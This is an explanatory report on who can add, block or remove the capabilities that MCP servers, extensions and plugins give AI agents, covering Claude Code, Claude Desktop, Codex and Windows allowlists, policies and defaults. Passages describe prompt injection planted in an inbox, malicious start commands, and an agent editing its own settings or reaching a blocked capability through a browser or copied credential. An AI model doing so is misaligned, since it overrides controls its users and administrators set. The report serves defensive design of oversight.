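# Who controls the capabilities that local software gives an AI agent, and what oversight can rely on

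## How software on a computer gives an AI agent a new capability

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. On its own, the model only produces text. Someone who asks it to send an email gets a draft, which they then have to paste into a mail program and send. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user of such a model as its hands, performing each step the model suggests.

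An agent on a personal computer can often do more because someone installed ordinary software that lets it read files, send mail or operate a browser. Control over the agent therefore depends largely on who installs and configures that software, which account it runs under and who can remove it.

### The client, the tool and the server

The client is the application that runs the agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The client passes the conversation to the model and acts on what the model produces. A tool is one operation the client offers the model, such as "read file" or "send message".

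Some tools come with the client, and others come from separate programs. A common way to connect such a program is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server can be a remote service or a local process, meaning another program on the same computer.

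The current version of the MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026. The maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). In the specification, "host" means the whole application and "client" means a component inside it that talks to a single server. Other writing, including Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, often uses "client" for the whole application, which is also what it means here.

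Most of the specification's rules on consent to individual tool calls use "should" rather than "must". A "should" is a strong recommendation, so a client can depart from it and still conform to the standard, whereas a client that breaks a "must" does not conform.

### From installation to a sent message

Suppose an employee uses Claude Desktop on a company laptop and wants the agent to handle her mail. She installs a local MCP server for mail. This program only fetches and sends messages, and the company's mail provider still stores them. It offers two tools, `read_messages` and `send_message`.

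Claude Help Center's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026) describes two ways she can install it. She can open the settings, browse a directory of extensions that Anthropic has reviewed and click "Install". If the server is not in the directory, perhaps because the company's own developers wrote it, she can select a package file by hand in the advanced settings. The package holds the server program and a manifest, a short file with information about the server and the settings it needs. On a Team or Enterprise plan, the plan's owners can switch public extensions on or off for everyone and upload their own, but policies on the machine override those choices.

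A local server is code on the user's laptop, and it can do harm when it starts, before the model has called any tool. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, warned that a client with one-click set-up could run a command embedded in a link without showing it to the user. The proposal, now final, requires the client to show a dialog with the exact command, all its arguments and a warning, and to proceed only if the user approves. Delimarsky noted that users may still approve a malicious command, and that a skilled attacker can write one that looks legitimate. The requirement applies only to new installations, so servers already on a machine keep working without the dialog.

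The client now needs a configuration entry that names the server and gives the command that starts it, along with any settings. Users used to write these entries by hand in JSON, a plain-text data format, but desktop extensions spare them that work. The start command deserves the most attention because anyone who can write the entry chooses what runs. That could be another program, or an agent with a tool for editing files. Model Context Protocol lists a malicious start command inserted into a client's configuration as one of the attacks on local servers.

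The mail server also needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to sign in to the mail provider. The employee types this into a settings form. Claude Desktop encrypts the credential only if the server's developer has marked that field as sensitive in the manifest. The encryption uses the operating system's secure storage, which is Keychain on a Mac and Credential Manager on Windows.

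Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines a procedure for clients to get access to servers over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The procedure is optional, and a local server of the usual kind should not follow it. It should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning what the laptop and the client supply when it starts. The procedure therefore does not limit what the mail credential can open. If that credential opens the whole mailbox, the server can reach all of it, however few tools it offers.

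Once the program, entry and credential are in place, the client can start the server. It launches the server as a subprocess, a program that another program starts and manages, and the two exchange messages over the subprocess's standard input and output. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls this arrangement "stdio". It has a security advantage over running a local server that listens on a network port, because only the client is connected to the server's input and output.

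The server has the same privileges as the client, though, and the client normally runs under the employee's own account. A server that she installed for her mail can therefore often read her documents too. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that clients start servers in a sandbox, a confined environment with little access to files or the network, and let users add access as needed. Under the protocol's architecture, a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the client enforces this by sending each server only what it needs. This rule covers only messages, so a server without a sandbox may still be able to open the files where the client keeps its records.

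Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a different arrangement, a preview feature of Windows that an administrator must turn on. Each agent gets an account separate from the user's, and by default Windows confines the MCP servers in its registry to the agent's workspace. The agent can request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. For each agent, the user chooses "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow", and Windows saves the choice.

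On the employee's laptop, the client sends the running server a `tools/list` request to learn which tools it offers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply gives each tool's name, a prose description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. For `send_message`, the arguments might be a recipient, a subject and a body. The client passes these definitions to the model, which has little other information for choosing a tool.

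The server's developer writes all of this. A tool definition can include annotations about the tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The tool list can also change later, so it may be unclear what an earlier approval still covers.

The employee types, "Answer the supplier's question about Friday's delivery." The model produces a structured request to call `read_messages`. After receiving the result, it produces another request to call `send_message` with a recipient and a text. MCP tools are designed to be "model-controlled", so the model can find and request them without the user naming one. A request has no effect until the client acts on it.

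The client can decide by a rule or ask the employee. Perhaps she allowed `read_messages` last week and ticked a box so the client would not ask again. That is a standing grant, a recorded permission that covers later calls until someone withdraws it. She has kept the prompt for `send_message`, so the client shows her the recipient and the text and waits for her answer.

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be in the loop and able to deny a tool call. Applications should make clear which tools the model has, signal when one runs and present confirmation prompts. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. For all tool calls, they should show the user the inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks, and log tool use for audit. The specification lets each implementation choose its own form of user interaction.

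The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), had a broader principle that users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations. The protocol's messages do little to enforce either wording. The request that reaches the server, `tools/call`, must carry the tool's name and some metadata about the client and the protocol version, and it also carries the arguments. None of these fields records that a person agreed, so the server cannot determine from the message whether the employee read the draft, clicked without looking or never saw a prompt.

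In the current version of the protocol, the server may respond to a call by requesting more input, which the client collects before sending the call again. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a confirmation or a missing parameter as typical reasons for such a request. A careful developer could use this to have the employee confirm every recipient outside the company. The question still goes through the client, which controls how it is presented to her.

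Once the employee approves, the client sends `tools/call`, the server logs in to the mail provider with the stored credential, and the message goes out from her address. Depending on the credential, the message may look the same in the provider's log as one she wrote herself. Microsoft's stated goals for Windows include letting people tell an agent's actions from a user's. Giving the agent a separate account on the laptop helps with that for local files, but does little for mail if the agent's server signs in with the employee's own password.

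### What the laptop now stores

The set-up has left five separate things behind, and different people can change them.

| Stored item | In the example | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The mail server's files on disk | The employee, an administrator, and the developer through updates |
| Configuration entry | The server's name, start command and settings | The employee, an administrator, and any program that can write to the client's settings |
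| Grant | "Always allow `read_messages`" | The employee in the client, within the limits her organisation sets |
| Operating-system permission | Access to folders for the client or the agent's account | The employee in the system settings, or an administrator for the whole machine |
| Credential | The password or token for her mailbox | The employee can delete the local copy; she or the company's mail administrator can cancel it at the provider |

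The developer's place in the first row is easy to overlook. Extensions from Anthropic's directory update automatically by default, according to Claude Help Center, while users of privately distributed extensions have to install each new package themselves. By clicking once to install a directory extension, the employee can therefore end up with later versions that she has never looked at.

No row lists the agent as someone who normally makes these changes, but the agent may still be able to make some of them if it has a tool that writes files or runs commands under her account.

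### Tools and capabilities

A tool is one operation that the agent can call, while a capability is an effect that the agent can bring about by any route. (MCP documents use "capability" more narrowly, for a protocol feature that a client or server declares, such as support for tools.) Blocking a tool may therefore not remove the capability. If the employee blocks `send_message`, the client will stop offering it, but the agent can still send mail if it can drive a browser in which she is logged in to her webmail, or if it has a command line and a copy of the credential.

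Two tools can also give an agent a capability that neither provides alone. An agent that can read the employee's messages with `read_messages` and write to strangers with `send_message` can pass her private mail to an outsider, even if she never asked it to. Microsoft warns of cross-prompt injection, in which malicious text in a document or on a screen overrides the agent's instructions and leads it to leak data or install malware. Anyone with the employee's address can plant such text in her inbox. Someone who reviews the two tools separately may find both reasonable and miss what they allow together.

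Disabling, uninstalling and revoking each remove something different. If the employee disables the mail server, the client stops loading it, but the program and the credential stay where they are, so she can restore the tools by enabling it again. Uninstalling deletes the program from the laptop, but the mail provider may still accept the credential from any other program that holds a copy, which is one form of residual access. Revoking cancels the permission or the credential itself. If she only revokes the credential at the provider, the server can still start and list both its tools, but the login fails when the agent calls one.

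## Finding out who can add, block and remove a capability

The employee installed the mail server herself, but her company's IT department can stop it from loading, Anthropic can change which servers the client accepts, and the server's developer can publish a version with different tools. Anyone who wants to rely on a limit to what the agent can do first has to find out who could remove that limit.

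### Mapping control

To find out who controls a capability, a company can start with its effect, for example "the agent can send mail from this address", and list every route to it. On the employee's laptop, the routes are the mail server, a browser logged in to her webmail, and a command line with a copy of the credential. The company should map each route separately, because someone who controls the server may have no say over the browser. It can also check which servers people use. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, as of 22 September 2026 Claude Code could export usage records that include the names of servers and tools.

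Next, list the parties:

- The user runs the client under her own account.
- The device administrator has administrator rights on the computer. In a company this is usually the IT department, working through device management software such as Intune or Jamf.
- The organisation owner administers the company's account with the client's vendor and can change settings from a web console.
- The client vendor writes and updates the client.
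- The software developer writes and updates the server, extension or plugin.
- The agent can do whatever its tools allow with the user's file rights.

One person can hold several of these roles. When the employee uses a personal account at home, she is her own device administrator and there is no organisation owner.

There are four questions to answer about each party. Can it add the capability, so that the agent can use it? Can it block the capability while leaving the software in place? Can it remove the software or its configuration entry? Can it restore the capability after someone else has blocked or removed it? The last question matters a great deal for oversight, because a block that the employee can undo works only as long as she accepts it.

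A block may not cover software that is already on the machine, so each one needs to be checked for this. Claude Desktop has a version, which Anthropic calls a third-party deployment, that runs on an organisation's own model provider. As of 3 December 2026, according to Anthropic, an administrator of that version could stop users from uploading plugins, which are packages that can bundle servers with other additions, but plugins uploaded earlier stayed in place. A different setting, which shut off the plugin catalogues that users had added, also stopped installed plugins from loading. Those plugins remained on the device and came back when the administrator lifted the setting.

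The last step is to try the action, because a policy may never have reached the machine. To test a policy that limits Claude Code to a fixed set of servers, Anthropic suggests listing the servers on a managed machine and then trying to add an invented one. If the user's own servers still appear in the list, Claude Code isn't reading the policy file.

The table gives the answers for the local mail server in Claude Code, on a company laptop where nobody has set any restrictions, as of 22 September 2026. The rows for the vendor, the developer and the agent are partly inferred from who can update or edit the files involved.

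| Party | Add | Block | Remove | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes, for herself | Yes | Yes, unless an administrator has blocked it |
| Device administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the employee or the organisation owner has blocked it |
| Organisation owner | Only a remote version | Yes, through settings the client fetches | No, the program stays on the laptop | Only by lifting the organisation's own block |
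| Client vendor | By building it into the client | By changing the client | Not normally | By changing the client |
| Server's developer | New tools, through an update | By dropping a tool in an update | Sometimes, through a plugin catalogue | By publishing the tool again |
| Agent | If it can edit her settings or run commands | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition, within the employee's limits |

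A vendor can restore a capability that an administrator has blocked. Before version 2.1.259 of Claude Code, every server in a company's fixed set also had to pass the allowlist, if the company had one, so an administrator could include a server in the set and use the allowlist to block it. In 2.1.259, most servers in the fixed set skip the allowlist, so a server blocked this way starts loading when the user first launches the new version. Neither the user nor the administrator gets a notice. Anthropic advises administrators to add such servers to the denylist before their users upgrade.

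An operating system's vendor can also have some control over capabilities. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) requires developers of MCP servers for Windows to sign their code, partly so that it can be revoked. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) extends the signing rule to agents that integrate with Windows. Both documents set out plans and principles, and neither reports that Microsoft has revoked any code.

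The developer's power depends on how the software was installed. As of 3 December 2026, if automatic updates were on for a plugin's catalogue, Claude Code updated the plugin in local sessions of Claude Desktop without asking the user. The new version's servers were running by the next session at the latest. If a catalogue was set to remove delisted plugins, Claude Code uninstalled any plugin the catalogue stopped listing and deleted its saved options, according to Anthropic.

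The agent's row is based on the employee's, because an agent that can run commands under her account may be able to add a server with `claude mcp add`, as she can. The agent normally cannot write to the system directories that hold the company's policy. On Windows, however, Claude Code also accepts a policy from a part of the registry that the user can write to. As of 31 August 2026, Claude Code gave that policy the lowest rank and used it only when no administrator's policy was present, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*.

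### Claude Code's patterns

Managed settings are configuration that an organisation deploys to its members' machines. As of 31 August 2026, they overrode the user's own settings in Claude Code, except in a few cases where a user's stricter value still applied. An organisation can use them to restrict MCP servers in several ways. The patterns below come from Anthropic, as of 22 September 2026.

Without restrictions, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any MCP server to it. Anthropic's review of its directory does not include a security audit of any MCP server.

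With a soft allowlist, the organisation lists approved servers in its managed settings, and Claude Code adds any servers the user has listed in her own. If the mail server is missing from the company's list, the employee can put it on hers, so the company's list works as a recommendation.

A managed-only allowlist adds one setting, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore every allowlist except the organisation's. Employees still have to add approved servers themselves. Claude Code has no built-in registry of servers to browse, so the organisation has to publish its list somewhere, such as an internal wiki. A similarly named setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, locks only permission rules, so an administrator who sets it by mistake leaves the server allowlist unlocked.

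With a fixed set of MCP servers, every user gets the same ones and nobody can add others, whether by hand, through a plugin or with a command-line option. The administrator defines the set in `managed-mcp.json`, a file in a system directory. Writing to that directory requires administrator rights on the machine, and the web console cannot deliver the file, so an organisation owner who does not also control the laptops cannot impose a fixed set. If the file lists no servers, it turns off nearly all MCP servers.

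The company delivers provided servers through managed settings, in addition to any servers the user adds. The employee cannot edit or remove them, but she can switch them off for herself. Provided servers must be remote, so an entry cannot name a program to run on the user's machine. The company could not deliver the employee's local mail server this way and would have to run one at an HTTPS address instead. This pattern needs version 2.1.259 or later, and older versions ignore the setting.

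An administrator can also use provided servers to add a capability while the employee is working. When the company adds an entry, Claude Code connects running interactive sessions to the server as soon as the new settings arrive, without a restart. When the company deletes the entry, those sessions disconnect from it, but a non-interactive run keeps the server until the run ends.

A company can also use a narrower pattern, such as having only a denylist, which blocks known bad servers and lets everything else load. Another narrower pattern stops users from adding servers through their own configuration files but still lets servers from plugins load.

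### The order in which Claude Code checks a server

Before it loads a server, Claude Code goes through these steps in order:

1. It merges the lists. Denylist entries from every level of settings go into one denylist. Allowlist entries go into one allowlist, unless the organisation has set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, in which case only the managed entries count.
2. It checks the denylist. If the server matches any entry, Claude Code blocks it, and nothing overrides the match.
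3. It checks the allowlist. If nobody has set one, the server loads. If there is one, the server has to match an entry of the right type. (An empty list and a missing list have different effects, and a match on a server's name is weaker than a match on its command.)

Claude Code doesn't check its built-in servers or most of the organisation's own servers against the allowlist. It repeats the procedure when a user reconnects a server or turns a disabled one back on, so switching a server off and on again doesn't get around a new block.

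The merging step explains why a user can always block a server but can add one only under some patterns. When the company has a soft allowlist, a server that an employee has configured loads if it is on either the company's allowlist or her own, and on neither denylist. When the company has a managed-only allowlist, her own allowlist is ignored, so the server loads if it is on the company's allowlist and on neither denylist. No setting disables her denylist, so she can always use it to block a server.

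So the mail server does not load if either the company or the employee denies it, even if the other approves it, and the company cannot use its own lists to override her denial. The one exception is servers that the application running the session registers inside its own process, which skip all three steps. These include the connectors that the desktop app delivers to its local sessions, which the organisation governs from its account settings instead.

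Applied to the mail server, the patterns give the employee these powers, as of 22 September 2026:

| Pattern | Can she add it? | Can she block it for herself? | Can she remove it? | Who can overrule her choice to add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody, until an administrator sets a policy |
| Soft allowlist | Yes, by also listing it in her own settings | Yes | Yes | An administrator, but only with the denylist |
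| Managed-only allowlist | Only if the company has listed it | Yes | Yes | An administrator, with either list |
| Fixed server set | No | Yes, with her own denylist | No | The device administrator decides what is in the set |
| Provided servers | Yes, her own local copy | Yes, both her copy and the company's remote version | Her copy, but not the company's version | An administrator, with the denylist |

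The employee may not be able to tell which row applies to her. If she tries to add a blocked server, she gets an error that mentions enterprise policy. If a new policy blocks a server she already uses, the server disappears from her list without warning. Anthropic tells administrators to inform users. A user who doesn't know about the policy might think the missing server is a fault and look for another way to get to her mail.

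### When two administrators disagree

The device administrator and the organisation owner may be different people with different policies. Anthropic's two clients rank them in opposite orders.

As of 31 August 2026, Claude Code ranked settings from the web console first, policies from device management software second, and a settings file on the machine third. By default, it used the highest-ranked source that contained any policy and ignored most of what the others contained. If an IT department had put a managed-only allowlist in the settings file on each laptop, and the organisation owner then used the web console to set only a default model, Claude Code would stop applying the allowlist. It would show no warning, although the `/status` command would name the sources it skipped. According to Anthropic, organisations with version 2.1.242 or later could set Claude Code to merge the sources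 instead.

According to Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop*, as of 10 November 2026 the computer's policy overrode the organisation's in the standard version of the app, even if the computer's policy was less strict. The organisation's settings are tied to the account, so they do not apply when someone signs in on the same laptop with a personal account. An owner can set the app to block personal accounts, but anyone who uses the computer can remove the block, and it ends if the member does not use the organisation's account on that computer for 30 days. A device administrator can set a longer-lasting requirement through device management.

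According to the same document, an owner who turns off "Allow local MCP servers" stops only the servers that users add by hand. The employee installed her mail server as a desktop extension, and extensions can still run local servers until the owner also chooses "Block all desktop extensions". The name of the first setting could therefore mislead her company into thinking that it stops her mail server.

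A policy may also not apply to some kinds of session on the same laptop. Cowork, another part of Claude Desktop, runs on Claude Code, but as of 31 August 2026 its sessions never fetched Claude Code settings from the web console. On the user's own machine, they read the device's policies by default, but those policies were not present if the organisation required Cowork to run in a full virtual machine. The map therefore needs a separate check for each kind of session in which the agent can reach her mail.

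### Requirements and defaults in Codex

Codex administrators can issue requirements or managed defaults. As of 6 June 2026, users could not override a requirement. If their configuration conflicted with one, Codex fell back to a permitted value and notified them. A managed default set only the starting value. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, users could change it during a session, but Codex reapplied it at the next start.

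Suppose the company wants Codex to write files only in the project folder. It can set that as the default sandbox mode, but the employee can still switch to full access for the rest of the session. To rule out full access, the company has to issue a requirement that lists only the narrower modes. The managed defaults file is in a system directory on Linux and macOS. On Windows it is in the employee's home folder, where she can normally edit it, and so can an agent with her file rights.

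For MCP servers, a requirement works much like Claude Code's managed-only allowlist. Codex enables a server only if its name and its command or address match an approved entry. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, an undated guide whose examples use GPT-5.4, also describes a command-line option that lets users switch off a single server for one run. But managed defaults override such options at launch. If the company's defaults turned the server on, the employee would have to change the setting after the session had started.

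Requirements can also cover the other routes to her mailbox. An administrator can disable Codex's use of the browser, which stops its browser tools from reaching her webmail, and can block it from reading the folder that holds a copied credential. On native Windows, as of June 2026, that block applied to Codex's own file tools but not to shell commands, so the agent might still read the credential from the command line.

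Codex's requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, from macOS device management or from a file on the machine, in that order of precedence. Codex merges them field by field, so a lower source can fill in what a higher one leaves open. If the machine has no valid stored copy of the cloud requirements and the download fails, Codex starts without them. A company that depends on blocking a particular capability would be safer also putting that block in the file on the machine.

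By 19 November 2026 OpenAI described the same division more simply. Members can change defaults within the limits that requirements set, but they cannot relax the requirements. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* adds that a member's approval cannot override an administrator's restriction. According to an undated OpenAI set-up guide, the organisation can also switch off local Codex entirely for its members, who then get an error telling them to contact their administrator if they try to use it.

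### Managed servers in Claude Desktop

Administrators have more control over servers in the third-party deployment of Claude Desktop than they have over provided servers in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, as of 3 December 2026, an administrator could deploy remote or local servers to every device. These servers appeared in the user's list automatically, and the user could not remove them. The administrator could also lock the policy for each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". The employee's company could therefore deploy the mail server to everyone, lock `read_messages` to "allow" and lock `send_message` to "ask".

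The setting that deploys these servers, `managedMcpServers`, shares its name with a Claude Code setting but has a different format and wider scope. Its entries can start a program on the user's machine in this version of Claude Desktop, but not in Claude Code. An administrator who knows one product could easily make wrong assumptions about the other.

If the employee adds a local server with the same name as a managed one, or a similar name, Claude Desktop starts the company's server and marks hers as replaced. This is weaker than a block, because she can rename her server in the configuration file and use both, unless the administrator has turned off user-added local servers.

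Even with that switch and users' desktop extensions turned off, there are other ways to add servers. Plugins that users install can bundle remote servers, and a session in the app's Code section can load them from Claude Code's own configuration. An administrator has to restrict each of these separately. Users' skills, which are sets of instructions for the agent, have their own switch. As of the same date, a user could create a skill by asking Claude to save it during a conversation, in which case the agent itself adds to what is on the machine.

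### Who should hold the control

One of Microsoft's principles for agents on Windows, read literally, would rule out some of these arrangements. In a list last updated on 5 December 2025, Microsoft says that administrators, the local system account and other entities on a computer "should not have special access to an agent", and that only the owner on whose behalf the agent acts should have it. On the same page, Microsoft sets the goal that users approve all queries for their data and all actions taken.

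A good argument for the principle is that an agent that can read the employee's mail and write in her name has access to some of her most private data and much of her authority. An administrator who can direct that agent can read her messages or send one as her, and his actions may be recorded as hers. Under Microsoft's October 2025 principles, an agent receives only the access the user explicitly gives it, and that access can be revoked at any time.

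Microsoft nevertheless gives organisations a good deal of control over agents, beyond the administrator's switch for the agent features in Windows. At its Ignite conference in November 2025, it announced policies to let IT departments govern employees' use of agents (*Ignite 2025*, 2025). By 24 April 2026, preview builds of Windows had a policy for agent connectors, Microsoft's term for MCP servers that link agents to apps. According to *Policy CSP WindowsAI*, the default was "User in control", but an organisation could force connectors on or off for the whole device. The policy was available in the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions, but not in Pro.

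Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2 June 2026) describes Agent 365, which lets organisations discover and manage the agents on employees' machines, starting with OpenClaw and later including Claude Code. An IT department can use Intune to require an agent to run in isolation and to restrict which files it can access.

These policies can be compatible with the ownership principle if "special access" means access to the owner's data and authority. Forcing connectors off doesn't let an administrator read or send the employee's mail. Forcing them on is harder to defend, because it removes the employee's choice of whether to have them. Logging is also a difficult case. As of December 2026, Anthropic explained how to deploy a hook, a command that the client runs automatically at a set point, to record every prompt that users type. This can show a company nearly everything an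 employee asks her agent to do, which is special access by any ordinary reading. It may also be the company's only way to find out what the agent did.

Organisations can answer that the mailbox isn't only the employee's. It contains customers' messages and colleagues' attachments, and those people never agreed to her choice of software. If a malicious email makes the agent act against its user, the company bears much of the damage. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) adds that a valid credential might let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions anyone authorised. Security teams therefore have to verify on whose behalf the agent acts and keep its tasks within permitted bounds, which employees can hardly do for one another.

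Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named owner and an explicit purpose, and that its tools be centrally limited to approved actions. This guidance covers how organisations should design agents' access, but it does not settle what happens when the owner and the administrator disagree.

The argument for locking tools is much stronger for blocking a capability than for adding one or approving its use in the employee's place. If the IT department blocks the mail server because it thinks the server is dangerous, the employee loses some convenience, but the company and its customers avoid a risk that she could not accept for them. Vendors differ on whether an administrator can approve a capability's use for the employee. As of 19 November 2026, OpenAI's policy for browser use was that allowing an operation "does not approve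 it on a member's behalf". In Claude Desktop's third-party deployment, as of 3 December, an administrator could set a tool from an approved plugin to "allow", which removed the approval prompt even for scheduled runs with nobody at the computer.

Of Claude Code's patterns, the managed-only allowlist divides control most sensibly for a mail server like this one. The server loads only if the company has approved it and the employee has added it, so either of them can stop it. The allowlist works less well for software that monitors the agent, because the employee can stop that too.

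## Choosing whether a capability starts on or off

Each control in the previous section has a default, which applies on every machine where nobody has changed it. There are four separate defaults, and a product can be strict about one and loose about another, though vendors often sum them up as "off by default".

For the employee's mail server, the installation default determines whether the program is on her laptop before anyone asks for it, and the activation default determines whether it can run once it is there. The prompting default determines whether the agent can call `send_message` without asking her. If the developer later adds a `delete_message` tool, the inheritance default determines whether it starts with the permission she gave the older tools or with none.

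By default, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork (a different product from the Cowork in Claude Desktop) asks the user before certain actions, including writing files, according to *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (Brink, 2026). The user can turn on a switch that lets it do some things without asking, such as taking screenshots and interacting with web pages. Even with the switch on, it always asks for approval or hands control back to the user for other actions, including payments and sending email.

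### The Windows switch for agents

Certain test builds of Windows include a preview feature that gives agents their own accounts and workspaces. It is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. The setting covers the whole device, so turning it on enables the feature for every user. Brink's *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* shows that the setting corresponds to a single value in the machine-wide part of the registry, and that only an administrator can turn it off.

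Microsoft described this differently in October 2025, writing that Copilot Actions, an agent that works on local files, would run only if "the user" turned the setting on. The user and the administrator are usually the same person on a home computer with one account, but they may be different people on a family computer or a company laptop. A standard user there cannot turn the feature on or off, and may never see the dialog that the administrator had to confirm.

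In the November 2025 preview, the other defaults were much looser than the switch. Once the feature was on, agents in the workspace could request six folders in the user's profile (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), and Windows gave them read and write access. Copilot Actions needed the user's authorisation only for data outside these folders. Users could limit access to the six folders only by turning the whole feature off. Windows Latest, a news site that tried the switch in build 26220.7262, called the workspace a potential security disaster, though it found that the workspace did not work yet.

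This was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own principle that an agent gets only the access its user explicitly gives it. The two are consistent only if one administrator's click counts as explicit permission from everyone who uses the computer.

Microsoft then changed the default so that, from preview build 26100.7344, Windows asks the user for consent when an agent requests access to the six folders. Each agent also has its own settings page, where the user can change that answer and how long it lasts. Microsoft's support page describes these controls but still includes the older advice to turn the feature off, so a reader could miss the option of controlling each agent's access instead.

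| Default | Build 26220.7262, November 2025 | Preview builds from 26100.7344 |
|---|---|---|
| The switch itself | Off | Off |
| The six folders | Agents get access on request | Windows asks the user |
| Agent connectors | Not yet supported in the workspace | Windows asks the user |
| Apps installed for all users | Available to agents | Available to agents |

The inheritance default in the last row did not change. If the IT department later installs an accounting program for all users, agents in the workspace can use it too. To prevent this, the department has to install the program only for particular users. However, agents do not inherit permissions from one another, so a new agent does not start with an older agent's folder access.

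Leaving the feature off also means going without a protection. Microsoft says the feature has no AI capabilities of its own and calls it a security feature because it keeps an agent's activity separate from the user's. Leaving it off keeps Copilot Actions away from the employee's files, but it doesn't restrict Claude Code, which can run under her own account with all her file rights whether or not Windows can create separate accounts for agents.

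A year after the preview began, Copilot Actions was open only to some members of the Windows Insider testing programme, outside the European Economic Area, according to Clubic's *Windows 11*, a French report on Microsoft's Ignite conference of November 2026. Microsoft announced further file actions for Copilot at the conference, such as finding, moving and renaming files, but gave no release date. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot potrà spostare e rinominare i file del PC con un comando* reports that Copilot asked for consent in the demonstration before it touched anything, and that the user could not give permanent approval. Clubic adds that Microsoft had not explained how its existing isolation and folder permissions would apply to the new actions.

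Microsoft has kept other agent features optional too. In April 2026, agents on the Windows taskbar reached the last test stage before public release. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026) reported that Windows would not turn them on automatically.

By October 2026 Microsoft had also released a stricter design for general use. Its post *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) describes containers in which an agent can reach only the files and network destinations that a developer or administrator has listed. Access to everything else is off by default, and the agent cannot add to the list. But an agent runs in such a container only if its developer has built in support for it. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* names GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex among the products that do. Millward (2026)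 reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that policies that would let IT departments manage some of these containers through Intune were still due "soon".

### Two allowlists that start open

An allowlist doesn't protect a company until someone turns it on. Claude Desktop's allowlist for extensions is off by default, and members of a Team or Enterprise plan can install any extension in the directory until an owner enables it, according to Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist*.

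Turning the list on reverses the default. Members can install only the extensions that an owner has added to the list, and can't install a package file by hand. Claude Desktop also deletes the extensions they already have, so Anthropic advises owners to set the list up outside working hours. The employee would lose her mail server and have to reinstall it herself once an owner had approved it. If the mail server is the company's own, the owner has to upload the package and then add it to the team's list in a separate step.

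The open default therefore becomes harder to change over time. On the day a company adopts Claude Desktop, turning the list on disrupts nobody. A year later, the owner has to either find out which extensions people depend on or remove tools they are still using, and both are good reasons to delay.

Claude Code's allowlist for MCP servers has no on-off switch. It takes effect when someone writes the setting `allowedMcpServers`, and a missing list has almost the opposite effect to an empty one. Anthropic gives these results:

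| Setting | Missing | Empty | With entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Every server can load | Only exempt servers can load | Only matching and exempt servers can load |
| Denylist | Blocks nothing | Blocks nothing | Blocks matching servers |

The exempt servers are those built into Claude Code and most of those that the organisation itself supplies.

Suppose an administrator wants to withdraw approval from the last server on the allowlist. If he deletes only the entry, leaving empty brackets, Claude Code blocks every server that users have added. If he deletes the whole line, and nobody has set an allowlist anywhere else, every server can load. The two edits look similar in the file. With a denylist, the choice between them doesn't matter, because a missing list and an empty one both block nothing.

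Even if the list in the company's settings is empty, the employee can still approve the mail server in her own file unless the company has also set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`.

An allowlist can block more than its author intended. Claude Code matches remote servers by web address and local ones by the exact command that starts them. If a company's allowlist contains only the address of an approved calendar service, no local server can match it, so the list also blocks an employee's local mail server. An entry can also identify a server by name alone, but users choose those names, and Anthropic warns that a name entry is not a security control.

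Claude Code treats a list that never reached the machine the same as one that nobody wrote. If a company delivers its allowlist in a file and the file ends up in the wrong folder, users can connect whatever they like.

Claude Code is more careful with remote servers that an organisation provides through its web console. On a machine with a stored copy of the settings, it holds these servers back until Anthropic's service confirms the settings for that session. If the confirmation fails, the session runs without them. A failed download therefore removes a capability, whereas in Codex, as the previous section described, it can leave out a restriction. The cautious behaviour is right for a mail server because an employee will notice and complain if her mail tools are missing, but nobody will complain about a missing restriction.

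### How strongly people stick to defaults

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies, with 73,675 participants in total, that measured how much more often people chose an option when it was the default. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of a group would choose an option when it isn't the default, an effect of this size would raise the share to roughly 77% when it is.

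The results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones. They also had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

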